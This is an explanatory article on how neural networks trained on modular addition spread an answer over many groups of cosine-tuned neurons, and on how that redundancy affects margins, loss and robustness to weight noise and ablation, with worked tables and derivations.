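# Redundancy in learned circuits: why neural networks spread one answer over many groups of weights, and how well the result withstands multiplicative noise

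## What does it mean for a network to store an answer redundantly?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers on examples until the function gives good answers, but nobody specifies how it should compute them. Researchers who study how trained networks work often find that a network computes the same answer several times, in separate groups of these numbers, and adds up the results. They call this redundancy. It affects how much damage a network can take before its answers go wrong. It also complicates a popular method for finding out what a part of a network does, which is to delete the part and see what changes. If another part does the same work, the deletion may change little.

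The field that takes networks apart in this way is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation.

### From weights to an answer

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer produces a raw score for each possible answer, called the answer's logit, which can be negative and can have any size.

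A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them:

probability of answer *j* = exp(logit *j*) / (sum of exp(logit *k*) over all answers *k*)

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through an example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to all three logits would change none of them.

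Training also needs a number for how bad an answer was. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Accuracy is cruder because it measures only whether the correct answer has the largest logit. The table assumes the picture shows a chicken, and starts with the textbook's logits before varying them. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest logit of any wrong answer.

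| Logits (cat, chicken, dog) | Margin | Probability of chicken | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.2, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | right |
| 2.1, 2.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.72 | right |
| 2.3, 2.2, 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.81 | wrong |
| 3.0, 6.6, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | right |

The loss barely changes between the second row and the third, but the answer does. From the first row to the last, the loss falls by a factor of twelve while accuracy stays the same. So a network that is right on every input can still lower its loss considerably by widening its margins, and training keeps pushing it to do so. In the first row the answer is already right, but the probability of chicken is 0.69 rather than 1, so the next training step still raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two.

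A margin is defined for a single input. Researchers often report an average over many inputs, which can be large even when a few inputs have margins close to zero. Those inputs fail first when something disturbs the weights.

More exactly, a network stores an answer redundantly when more components support the answer than the network needs to get it right. Suppose that three groups of neurons each add 2 to the right answer's margin over a particular rival, for a total of 6. Deleting one group reduces the margin to 4, and deleting two reduces it to 2, but the right answer still beats that rival with only one group left. The surplus groups therefore increase the margin without changing the accuracy.

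### Addition on a circle

Most of the exact knowledge about redundancy comes from one small problem, modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number *n* (the modulus) and giving the remainder. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as addition on a loop, like a clock face, where counting past the top starts again from the beginning. The network takes in two symbols and outputs 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. It starts with no information that the symbols stand for numbers or have an order.

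The problem has two properties that tasks involving photographs or sentences lack. One is that it has few possible inputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on addition modulo 113, which has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. The accuracy of such a network can therefore be measured on every possible input.

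Researchers can also read the learned method from the weights. After training, the weights that link a neuron to the numbers 0 to *n* − 1 follow a cosine wave, and the neuron's frequency is the number of times that wave repeats over the range. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies, so they replaced its logits with a formula of five cosine terms. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which means the part of the output that the formula left out had been slightly increasing the loss. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such a direct test. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the task a canonical problem for studying how networks learn. However, modular addition was not chosen to resemble language, so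 its lessons may not hold for larger networks.

These networks also tend to memorize their training examples well before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. In their experiments, grokking depends on regularization, which is any pressure that keeps a network simple. They used weight decay, which pulls every weight a little toward zero at each training step. According to He and colleagues, the delay comes from a contest between two forces. Reducing the loss dominates at first and produces a network that has memorized its examples. Weight decay then removes whatever the general method doesn't need, leaving only that method. The same two forces matter for redundancy, because larger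 weights would widen the margin and so lower the loss, but weight decay penalizes them.

### Where the surplus can sit

All the neurons with one frequency, together with the weights into and out of them, form a weight group, or cluster. A group can itself contain redundancy. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has only 11 distinct frequencies. All 11 appeared in the network, so each group had about 46 neurons on average. The neurons in a group differ in phase, the sideways shift of their cosine wave, and a group needs several phases for the errors of its individual neurons to cancel. Only neurons beyond the number needed for this are redundant.

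Redundancy can also exist between groups. Each frequency gives its own partial evidence about the sum, and the network adds the evidence up. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network can solve the task with a single frequency, though the margins are poor and training rarely ends there. The groups after the first are therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but they lower the loss. Whether to call them redundant depends on which measure one uses, and much of the vagueness in discussions of redundancy comes from not specifying this.

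The remaining possibility is that later layers repeat the work of earlier ones. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with up to four layers of neurons. In the networks without a transformer's attention mechanism, they could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of the same simple waves found in the first layer and keep 100% accuracy on the test questions. This suggests that later layers repeat some of the first layer's work, but it doesn't prove that they hold spare copies of the answer, because a later layer may be refining a result that the output needs. The same caution applies to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), which reports that deeper language models spread the same type of computation over more layers. Losing one of those layers may still make the computation fail.

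### Redundant parts and idle parts

Large networks usually have more neurons than they use, and an unused neuron is easily mistaken for a redundant one, since deleting either leaves the answers unchanged. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found that about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were nearly unused. The overall size of these neurons' outgoing weights was less than a tenth of the layer's average. Hardly anything such a neuron computes reaches the output, so it offers no protection if other neurons fail, though later training may make use of it.

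The margin distinguishes the two cases. If the earlier example of three groups that each add 2 also had a fourth that adds nothing, the answer would stay correct after deleting any one of the four. But deleting the fourth would leave the lead at 6, while deleting any of the others would reduce it to 4.

Some components escape this test as well. In language models, removing one component can activate another that was contributing nothing before. While everything is intact, such a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part to any method that scores components one at a time, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows. The remedy proposed there is to remove the main component first and then measure how much more each remaining one matters. ("Ablation" is the field's word for deleting or silencing a component.)

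Counting deletable neurons can also miss redundancy that is spread across many neurons. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks of various widths to imitate a fixed "teacher", so they knew in advance how complicated the task was. For each student, they counted how many independent directions of change in the weights they had to keep to recover its performance. One direction can combine small changes to all the weights at once. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron brought 10.8 more necessary directions. Beyond the teacher's width, each brought only 1.7 more, although it still added 21 weights. But when they pruned the same students by deleting weights or neurons for as long as performance held, the number of weights they had to keep continued to rise with width. Much of the redundancy was spread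 across the whole network, so deletion experiments give a lower estimate of it than counting directions does, at least in networks this small.

### Four ways to damage a network

To find out how much protection redundancy gives, researchers damage a trained network and measure its accuracy or loss again, without retraining.

Multiplicative noise multiplies each weight by its own random factor. McCracken and colleagues use the factor *e*^*s* with a random *s*. An *s* of 0.1 enlarges a weight by about 10.5%, an *s* of −0.1 shrinks it by about 9.5%, and no weight changes sign. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) instead draws the factor from between −*a* and *a*, so about half of the affected weights change sign, but it applies the noise only to a chosen fraction of the smallest weights. Because the two definitions differ this much, a network's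 tolerance to one kind of noise is little evidence of its tolerance to the other.

Additive noise adds a random amount to each weight, regardless of the weight's size. If two weights are 2.0 and 0.02, multiplying both by 1.1 gives 2.2 and 0.022, while adding 0.2 to both gives 2.2 and 0.22. The large weight changes equally in both cases, but the addition makes the small one eleven times larger. Additive noise can therefore destroy a pattern held in many small weights that multiplicative noise would leave nearly intact. A network can reduce the effect of additive noise by increasing all its weights, since a fixed amount of noise then matters less. Networks trained under additive noise do this, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), and adapt to multiplicative noise in a fundamentally different way. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues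 (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, prevent this adaptation from helping by scaling their additive noise to the largest weight in each block of weights. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) finds multiplicative noise less harmful "for the same intensity", but equal intensity does not mean an equal disturbance when one is a proportion and the other an amount.

Sager and colleagues randomly delete a growing share of a layer's neurons, up to 80%, and score the result by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share deleted. If a third of the neurons are idle, about one deletion in three barely affects accuracy, so a good score can reflect unused capacity as much as redundancy.

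In targeted deletion, the experimenter chooses which components to remove. Sager and colleagues either remove the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first or search at each step for the neuron whose loss hurts accuracy most. Deleting an entire weight group tests redundancy between groups directly. Deletion is multiplication by zero, but it removes a few components completely and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas multiplicative noise changes every component slightly, so the errors can cancel.

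### Changed weights and changed inputs

All four tests alter the network and keep its input fixed, whereas most research on robustness alters the input, for instance by blurring a photograph. A network that withstands one kind of change may not withstand the other. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits. Those trained to withstand maliciously altered images were at least as vulnerable to altered weights as an ordinary network, and training against altered weights did not reliably protect against altered images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small disturbances of the weights during training made networks somewhat better at resisting malicious inputs, while large ones made them worse.

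Weight errors and input errors are related, however, because a neuron in the first layer receives only the product of each weight and its input. A weight 10% too large therefore has the same effect as an input 10% too large. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) builds on a similar link, multiplying the weights by random factors during training to prepare networks for corrupted images.

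Jacobson and colleagues study robustness to changed weights because analog chips, which could run networks on less energy, store each weight as a physical conductance that varies from device to device and drifts over time. For modular addition, this is the only kind of robustness that applies. The inputs are separate symbols, so they can't be changed slightly, and replacing 55 with 56 gives a different problem with its own correct answer.

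## How does one group of neurons compute its share of the answer?

A single neuron in a modular addition network always raises the score of the same candidate answer most, and the input numbers only determine by how much. A group of neurons can still find the right answer because its neurons have different top answers, and those whose top answer is near the right one have the largest outputs.

### A single neuron

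McCracken and colleagues describe such a neuron with three formulas, and call any neuron that fits them a simple neuron. It has a frequency *f* and two shifts, *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, which say where its two input waves peak:

weight from input *a* = cos(2π*f*(*a* − *s*ₐ)/*n*)

weight from input *b* = cos(2π*f*(*b* − *s*ᵦ)/*n*)

weight to answer *k* = α · cos(2π*f*(*k* − *s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)/*n*)

The neuron adds its two input weights, applies its activation function, such as ReLU, to the sum, and multiplies the result by each output weight. These products are its contributions to the logits, and the positive number α sets their overall size. Some networks first turn each number into a list of learned values, called an embedding. For these, the first two formulas describe the combined effect of the embedding and the neuron's own weights.

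A clock face makes a small example, with *n* = 12, *f* = 1 and 30 degrees to the hour. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4. One neuron has both shifts at 3, so its input weights are cos 0° = 1 and cos 30° = 0.87. They add up to 1.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the output wave peaks at 3 + 3 = 6. A second neuron has both shifts at 4. Its input weights also add up to 1.87, but its output wave peaks at 8. With α = 1, the two neurons contribute these amounts:

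| Candidate answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Second neuron | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| Total | 1.62 | 2.80 | 3.23 | 2.80 | 1.62 |

Neither neuron's score is highest at 7, but their total is. The same two neurons contribute nothing for 9 + 10, which also comes to 7 on a clock face, because both sums are negative and ReLU turns them into zero. The group therefore needs other neurons with shifts on the far side of the circle.

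Trained neurons fit the formulas closely but not perfectly. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 neurons to about 16,000, on addition modulo 59. In the narrower networks, some neurons showed traces of a second frequency, which faded as the width grew. According to He and colleagues, ReLU itself causes some mixing of frequencies. After 30,000 training steps, a neuron that started with only frequency 1 had also acquired small input weights at frequencies 3 and 5 and small output weights at 2 and 3.

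### Why the output phase is the sum of the input phases

The wave in the third formula has no shift of its own and peaks at *s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ, so the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. This is called phase alignment. Without it, the useful part of a neuron's output would peak at the wrong answer, off by the size of the mismatch.

Trained networks come close to this rule. The network of He and colleagues uses the same weights for *a* and *b*, so each neuron has one input phase, and its output phase should be twice as large. When they plotted output phase against input phase for all 512 neurons, the points fell on the expected line. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave *a* and *b* separate weights and found mismatches clustered tightly around zero. The cluster was tighter with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain gradient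 descent.

He and colleagues also explain how training produces the alignment, for neurons that square their sum and start with small weights. Let *D* be the mismatch, twice the input phase minus the output phase. The weights grow at a rate proportional to cos *D*, while the two phases turn toward agreement at a rate proportional to sin *D*. A badly misaligned neuron therefore shrinks at first, but its phases keep turning. Once they agree, sin *D* is zero and the turning stops, while cos *D* is at its maximum and the weights grow fastest. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the same tendency for separate input weights from statistics of the training data, without assuming that the weights will form cosine waves.

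### How the unwanted terms cancel

The clock example left open why the total peaks at exactly the right place. The algebra is simplest for a neuron that squares its sum and has one phase φ for both inputs, so that its output phase is 2φ. Let *w* stand for 2π*f*/*n*, the angle the wave advances from one number to the next. The sum of the input weights is

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)

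Squaring it gives

2 cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · [1 + cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ)]

Multiplying by the output weight, cos(*wk* + 2φ), gives the neuron's contribution to answer *k*:

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *k*)) + 2 cos(*wk* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *k*) + 4φ)]

This decomposition comes from He and colleagues. The first term in the square brackets is the signal, which peaks at *k* = *a* + *b*. It does not contain φ, so it is identical in every neuron of the group. The other two terms are unwanted, and they differ from neuron to neuron because they depend on 2φ and 4φ.

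Now add up *N* neurons. The signal becomes *N* times as large. For the unwanted terms, it helps to picture each cosine as the horizontal part of an arrow of length 1 pointing at the given angle. Arrows that point evenly in all directions add up to nothing. The unwanted terms therefore vanish if the doubled phases balance in this way and the quadrupled phases do too:

sum of exp(2*i*φ) = 0 and sum of exp(4*i*φ) = 0, over all neurons in the group

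(He and colleagues print this condition with the sum inside the exponential, where it could never give zero, but their proof needs the version above.) What remains is the group's output:

*A* · cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*), with *A* = *N* · cos²(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*)

The height *A* depends on the inputs, but the peak is always at the right answer. Nearby answers score almost as high, which is one reason a network adds up several groups.

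Three squaring neurons are enough for exact cancellation. If their phases are 0°, 120° and 240°, the doubled phases are 0°, 240° and 120°, and the quadrupled phases are 0°, 120° and 240°. Both sets are evenly spaced, so both cancel. Two neurons are too few because their doubled phases would have to be 180° apart to cancel, and their quadrupled phases would then coincide. A group of this kind can be redundant if it has four or more neurons.

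ReLU needs more neurons than squaring because it bends the wave more sharply, which adds unwanted terms at higher multiples of the frequency. With perfectly even phases, five ReLU neurons leave an unwanted wave about 5% as large as the signal, and seven leave one about 2% as large. Consistent with this, Gromov found that a network with weights set by formula instead of training needed a larger width to reach 100% accuracy with ReLU than with squaring.

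The number of surplus neurons also depends on how evenly the phases are spaced. If the phases were random, the leftovers would shrink only in proportion to 1/√*N*. A group of 46 neurons, the average size in the modulo-23 network of He and colleagues, would still have leftovers of around 15%, and adding neurons would reduce them further. Gromov set his phases at random and noted that extra width creates redundancy because "each frequency appears several times with different random phases". Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than his formula did, which he attributes to training, since it can tune the individual phases to cancel better.

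Uneven phases don't change the shape of the group's output, because all the output weights are cosines of the same frequency, and any sum of such cosines is another cosine of that frequency. Poor cancellation does move the peak away from the right answer and change its height. McCracken and colleagues checked the peak's position by raising both inputs by 2, which should move each group's wave by 4. The waves moved by approximately that much. The researchers attribute part of the error to one group that had only four neurons.

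He and colleagues measured more directly how much uneven phases hurt performance. They built 128-neuron networks for addition modulo 23 and chose the phases themselves, using every frequency but restricting the phases to part of the circle.

| Share of the circle covered by the phases | Loss |
|---|---|
| one fifth | 4.82 |
| two fifths | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| three fifths | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| four fifths | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
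| all of it | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The first of these networks is worse than guessing, since giving all 23 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 3.14. The reversal between three fifths and four fifths probably arises because the unwanted terms depend on multiples of the phase. Doubling the phases turns four fifths of a circle into 1.6 turns, which balances slightly worse than the 1.2 turns produced by doubling three fifths.

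### Inputs that a group barely registers

Every neuron in the group has the factor cos²(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*), so cancellation does not remove it. The inputs 3 and 9, for example, lie opposite each other on the clock face, so their input weights are equal and opposite in every neuron with a shared phase. The whole group therefore outputs zero, however many neurons it has.

With an odd modulus the factor never reaches zero, but it can come very close. For 55 + 71 modulo 113, it is 0.999 for a group with frequency 7 and 0.0002 for a group with frequency 53. The second group contributes almost nothing to this sum, so the answer has to come from groups with other frequencies. With ReLU, the factor is the absolute value of the cosine instead of its square, so it is 0.014 for frequency 53. He et al. call this factor the "Achilles' heel" of the method. Redundancy within a group, in the form of more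 neurons with the same frequency, gives no protection here.

The same factor can also be read as a set of false peaks. Multiplying it out turns the group's output into

(*N*/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *k*)) + (*N*/4) · [cos(*w*(2*a* − *k*)) + cos(*w*(2*b* − *k*))]

The signal now has a constant height, but it comes with two waves half as high, which peak at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 55 + 71, these false peaks are at 110 and 29, and the right answer is 13.

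The weakness comes from giving *a* and *b* the same phase. In Gromov's version the two phases are independent, and the terms that peak at 2*a* and 2*b* contain the difference between the phases. That difference varies from neuron to neuron, so these terms cancel like the others, and *A* no longer depends on the inputs. How well they cancel depends on how evenly the phases are spread. In Gromov's formula-based network for addition modulo 97, faint traces of the false peaks remained, while the trained network showed only the correct peak.

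Published results disagree on this point. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks with separate weights for the two inputs. They report that the two phases are independent and evenly distributed, but their formula for the network's output still has the false peaks. Gromov's algebra shows that independent phases would remove those peaks, so the formula seems to fit only networks that use the same weights for both inputs.

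### Replacing the activation function

Most of this algebra assumed squaring, while these networks usually use ReLU. To justify the substitution, He and colleagues tested their trained modulo-23 network with other functions in place of ReLU, without retraining it.

| Function used after training | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (unchanged) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| absolute value of *x* | 0.000 | 100% |
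| *x*² | 0.000 | 100% |
| *x*⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| *x*⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| *e*^*x* | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| log(1 + *e*^(2*x*)) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| *x* | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| *x*³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

The two failures, *x* and *x*³, do no better than guessing, which would be right 4.3% of the time. Both are odd functions, so changing the sign of the input changes only the sign of the output. All the functions that worked have an even part, which stays the same when the input changes sign. ReLU has one too, since it equals half of *x* plus half of the absolute value of *x*.

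The arrangement of phases explains the difference. If two neurons have input phases half a turn apart, their input sums are equal and opposite. Their output phases are twice their input phases, so they differ by a full turn and the output waves are identical. The two neurons' contributions therefore cancel if the activation function is odd, because it gives them opposite values, and add up if it is even, because it gives them the same value. In a group whose phases cover the whole circle evenly, only the even part of the activation function reaches the logits.

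Functions as different as *x*⁸ and the absolute value change every neuron's output considerably, but the answers remain correct because the errors cancel across each group. However, this network was large for so small a modulus, and a narrower one might tolerate these changes less well. The test also doesn't cover training. He and colleagues report that networks trained with squaring are often unstable, because a few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

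### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues also describe a group's computation in terms of sets of numbers instead of waves. They illustrate this with moduli of 66 and 67.

With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has a wave that repeats every six numbers. If the wave peaks at 0, the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. The 66 numbers fall into six sets of 11, called cosets, according to their remainder after division by 6. The wave reaches its maximum of 1 for remainder 0, is 0.5 for remainders 1 and 5, and is negative for the rest.

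With a modulus of 67, the same frequency no longer divides the modulus, so the repetition is inexact. Moving from 0 to 6 advances the wave by 66/67 of a turn, and the response falls from 1 to 0.996. At 12 it is 0.982, and it keeps falling slowly with each further step of 6. It stays positive for 16 steps in either direction. McCracken and colleagues call these 33 numbers, including 0, an approximate coset, a set whose members the neuron treats similarly but not identically. More generally, an approximate coset contains all the numbers within a certain count of steps from a central one, with the step size chosen to move the wave as little as possible.

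A neuron responds strongly when *a* is a few steps from *s*ₐ and *b* is a few steps from *s*ᵦ, and it then adds most to the answers a few steps from *s*ₐ + *s*ᵦ.

The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact leaves 13 candidates and the second leaves 7, but only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees a single solution in this range because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91. Similarly, each group in the network gives high scores to a set of candidates, and the sum over the groups singles out one of them. McCracken and colleagues call the method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem because the network adds graded scores instead of crossing out candidates, and its frequencies need not divide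 the modulus.

The researchers had expected networks with a composite modulus to use the exact theorem. Some results support this, since networks trained on addition modulo 66 learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. But many networks had only one such frequency alongside several that did not divide the modulus, and neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. In 100,000 training runs modulo 91, frequencies with exact cosets were no more common than the rest.

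The theorem that neurons respond only on approximate cosets is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any cosine wave is positive on about half of the numbers, and those numbers always form an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies the theorem. The more important finding comes from their experiments, which show that neurons across many kinds of network have cosine-shaped weights, and approximate cosets are a convenient way to describe the consequence.

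### Clocks and pizzas

The idea of one shared method was a response to two earlier accounts that seemed to conflict. In both, the network first places *a* and *b* on a circle, at angles proportional to their values.

According to Nanda and colleagues (2023), the network adds the two angles to get the point on the circle for *a* + *b*, whose coordinates are cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Computing these requires multiplying coordinates of the original points, which they attributed to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the clock and described another, the pizza, in which the network averages the two original points to get the midpoint of the line between them. They found that training settings could determine which method a network learned, and that a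 single network could contain both.

The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between *a* and *b*, and its distance from the centre is the absolute value of cos(π*f*(*a* − *b*)/*n*), which is the weak factor again. When *a* and *b* are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the direction is lost. The network needs an even function because it has to score opposite directions alike. On the clock face, for example, 3 + 4 and 9 + 10 both give 7, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions, towards 3.5 and 9.5.

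McCracken and colleagues unify the two accounts by comparing neurons instead of whole circuits. They renumber the inputs for each neuron so that its wave completes only one cycle. First-layer neurons from a clock transformer, a pizza transformer and a network without attention then look almost the same. All three kinds of network can be seen as following one template, in which cosine-shaped neurons form groups, the neurons in each group have different phases, and the network adds up their outputs.

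Networks can carry out the template in different ways. In transformers with several layers, some later neurons contain waves in *a* + *b*, as a clock would produce, and separate waves in *a* and *b* are not enough to reproduce them. Multiplying coordinates is also a different operation from averaging points. Whether two such networks use the same algorithm depends on how narrowly "algorithm" is defined.

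### Irregular groups and the missing count

A few groups consist of neurons that combine several frequencies, usually multiples of one base frequency, rather than simple neurons. McCracken and colleagues found these and named them fine-tuning neurons, a name unrelated to retraining a finished model. In one network for addition modulo 91, one such group mixed the frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, in descending order of strength. About a quarter of their 100,000 runs contained such neurons, though they describe their counting method as approximate. They do not know how the training settings affect this share.

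McCracken and colleagues also do not know how many neurons a group of ReLU neurons needs. Their theory covers the number of groups, but its only bound on the size of a group is the trivial minimum of one neuron. In one group of 14 neurons with frequency 21, the pairs of input phases formed a regular grid, but such grids appeared in only about half of the groups. The others looked much more random, and the researchers could not say why. This makes the required size harder to determine because, as the estimates above show, the two arrangements would need very different numbers of neurons to achieve the same cancellation.

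A group's size also depends on its frequency. With a modulus of 66, groups with frequency 22 or 33 had far fewer neurons than other groups. This makes sense because a wave with frequency 33 takes only two values and one with frequency 22 only three, so there is less to cancel. But groups with some other frequencies that also give exact cosets were not smaller, and McCracken and colleagues don't explain why. Until someone finds the minimum group size for ReLU, we can't tell from a group's size alone how much of it is surplus.

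## How do several groups together open a gap between the right answer and its rivals?

One group of neurons gives the right answer its highest score, but some other answers score nearly as high. A second group with a different frequency also scores the right answer highest, but different answers come second. When the network adds the two sets of scores, the right answer gets the top score from both groups, while a rival that scores well in one group usually scores worse in the other.

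To see how large the gap becomes, suppose for now that every group produces a wave of height 1, whatever the inputs are. With *m* groups, the logit of answer *k* is

*h*(*k*) = sum of cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*) over the *m* frequencies *f*

At *k* = *a* + *b*, every cosine equals 1, so the right answer scores *m*. Every other score depends only on how far *k* is from the right answer, so the margin is the same for all inputs.

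### Thirteen possible answers

A modulus of 13 allows six different frequencies, because frequencies 7 to 12 produce the same cosines as 6 to 1. Answers equally far above and below the right answer get the same score, so six scores cover all twelve rivals. For 2 + 7 = 9, the rivals one place away are 8 and 10, and those six places away are 3 and 2.

| Places from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
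|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | 0.12 | −0.97 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.57 | −0.75 |
| 1 and 5 together | 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |
| 1, 3 and 5 together | 3 | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.71 | −2.07 |
| All six together | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

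Frequencies 1 and 5 each have a margin of only 0.11 on their own. But frequency 5's closest rivals are five places from the right answer, and frequency 1 adds −0.75 to those rivals' scores. The margin is 1.31 with both groups, 2.29 with three, and 6.5 with all six.

Part of this growth occurs simply because more groups produce larger logits, and multiplying all the logits by a constant widens the margin. For a fair comparison, the next table scales the waves so that their heights add up to 6 in every case.

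| Frequencies | Margin, each wave of height 1 | Margin, heights adding up to 6 | Probability of the right answer, heights adding up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 1, 5 | 1.31 | 3.93 | 0.91 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.29 | 4.59 | 0.96 |
| all six | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.98 |

Splitting the same total height between two frequencies, rather than putting it all in one, makes the margin almost six times as large. So the gain comes mostly from the groups having different wrong answers in second place.

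The margin also depends on which frequencies the groups use. Frequencies 1 and 2 both give high scores to the immediate neighbours of the right answer, so with waves of height 1 this pair has a margin of only 0.55. Adding frequency 3 raises it to 1.43, barely more than the margin for frequencies 1 and 5 alone. The best set of three, 1, 3 and 4, has a margin of 2.35.

With a total height of 6, no set of frequencies can produce a margin above 6.5. A cosine wave adds up to zero over all 13 answers, so if the right answer scores 6, the twelve rivals add up to −6 and average −0.5. The strongest rival can't score below that average, so the margin is at most 6.5. It reaches this limit only when all the rivals tie, which happens only when the network uses every frequency at equal height. For a general modulus *n*, the limit is the total height times *n*/(*n* − 1).

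### The maximum-margin theorem

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved the corresponding result for whole networks. They consider networks with one hidden layer, neurons that square their sum, separate input weights for *a* and *b*, and a prime modulus. The network's margin is its smallest margin over all possible inputs. Since larger weights would always widen it, they limit the size of the weights and ask which network then has the largest margin. With at least 4(*n* − 1) neurons, the answer is

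largest margin = √(2/27) / (√*n* · (*n* − 1))

Any network that reaches it has neurons with one frequency each and aligned phases, and uses every frequency from 1 to (*n* − 1)/2 at least once.

Their limit on the weights is unusual. The cubes of the neurons' sizes may add up to at most 1, where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cube fits a squaring neuron because doubling all its weights makes its output eight times as large. A limit on the sum of cubes is therefore a limit on the total height of the waves, which is fixed at 6 in the second table. Converting the limit into wave height and multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) gives exactly their formula.

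The proof also resembles the argument about averages. Which rival is strongest depends on the whole network, so Morwani and colleagues first compare the right answer with the average of its rivals. Each neuron contributes separately to this comparison. The best neurons each have a single frequency, and all frequencies work equally well. They then combine such neurons into a network in which all the rivals tie, so the average of the rivals equals the strongest. Their construction has 4(*n* − 1) neurons, or eight for each frequency, which comes to 448 for addition modulo 113.

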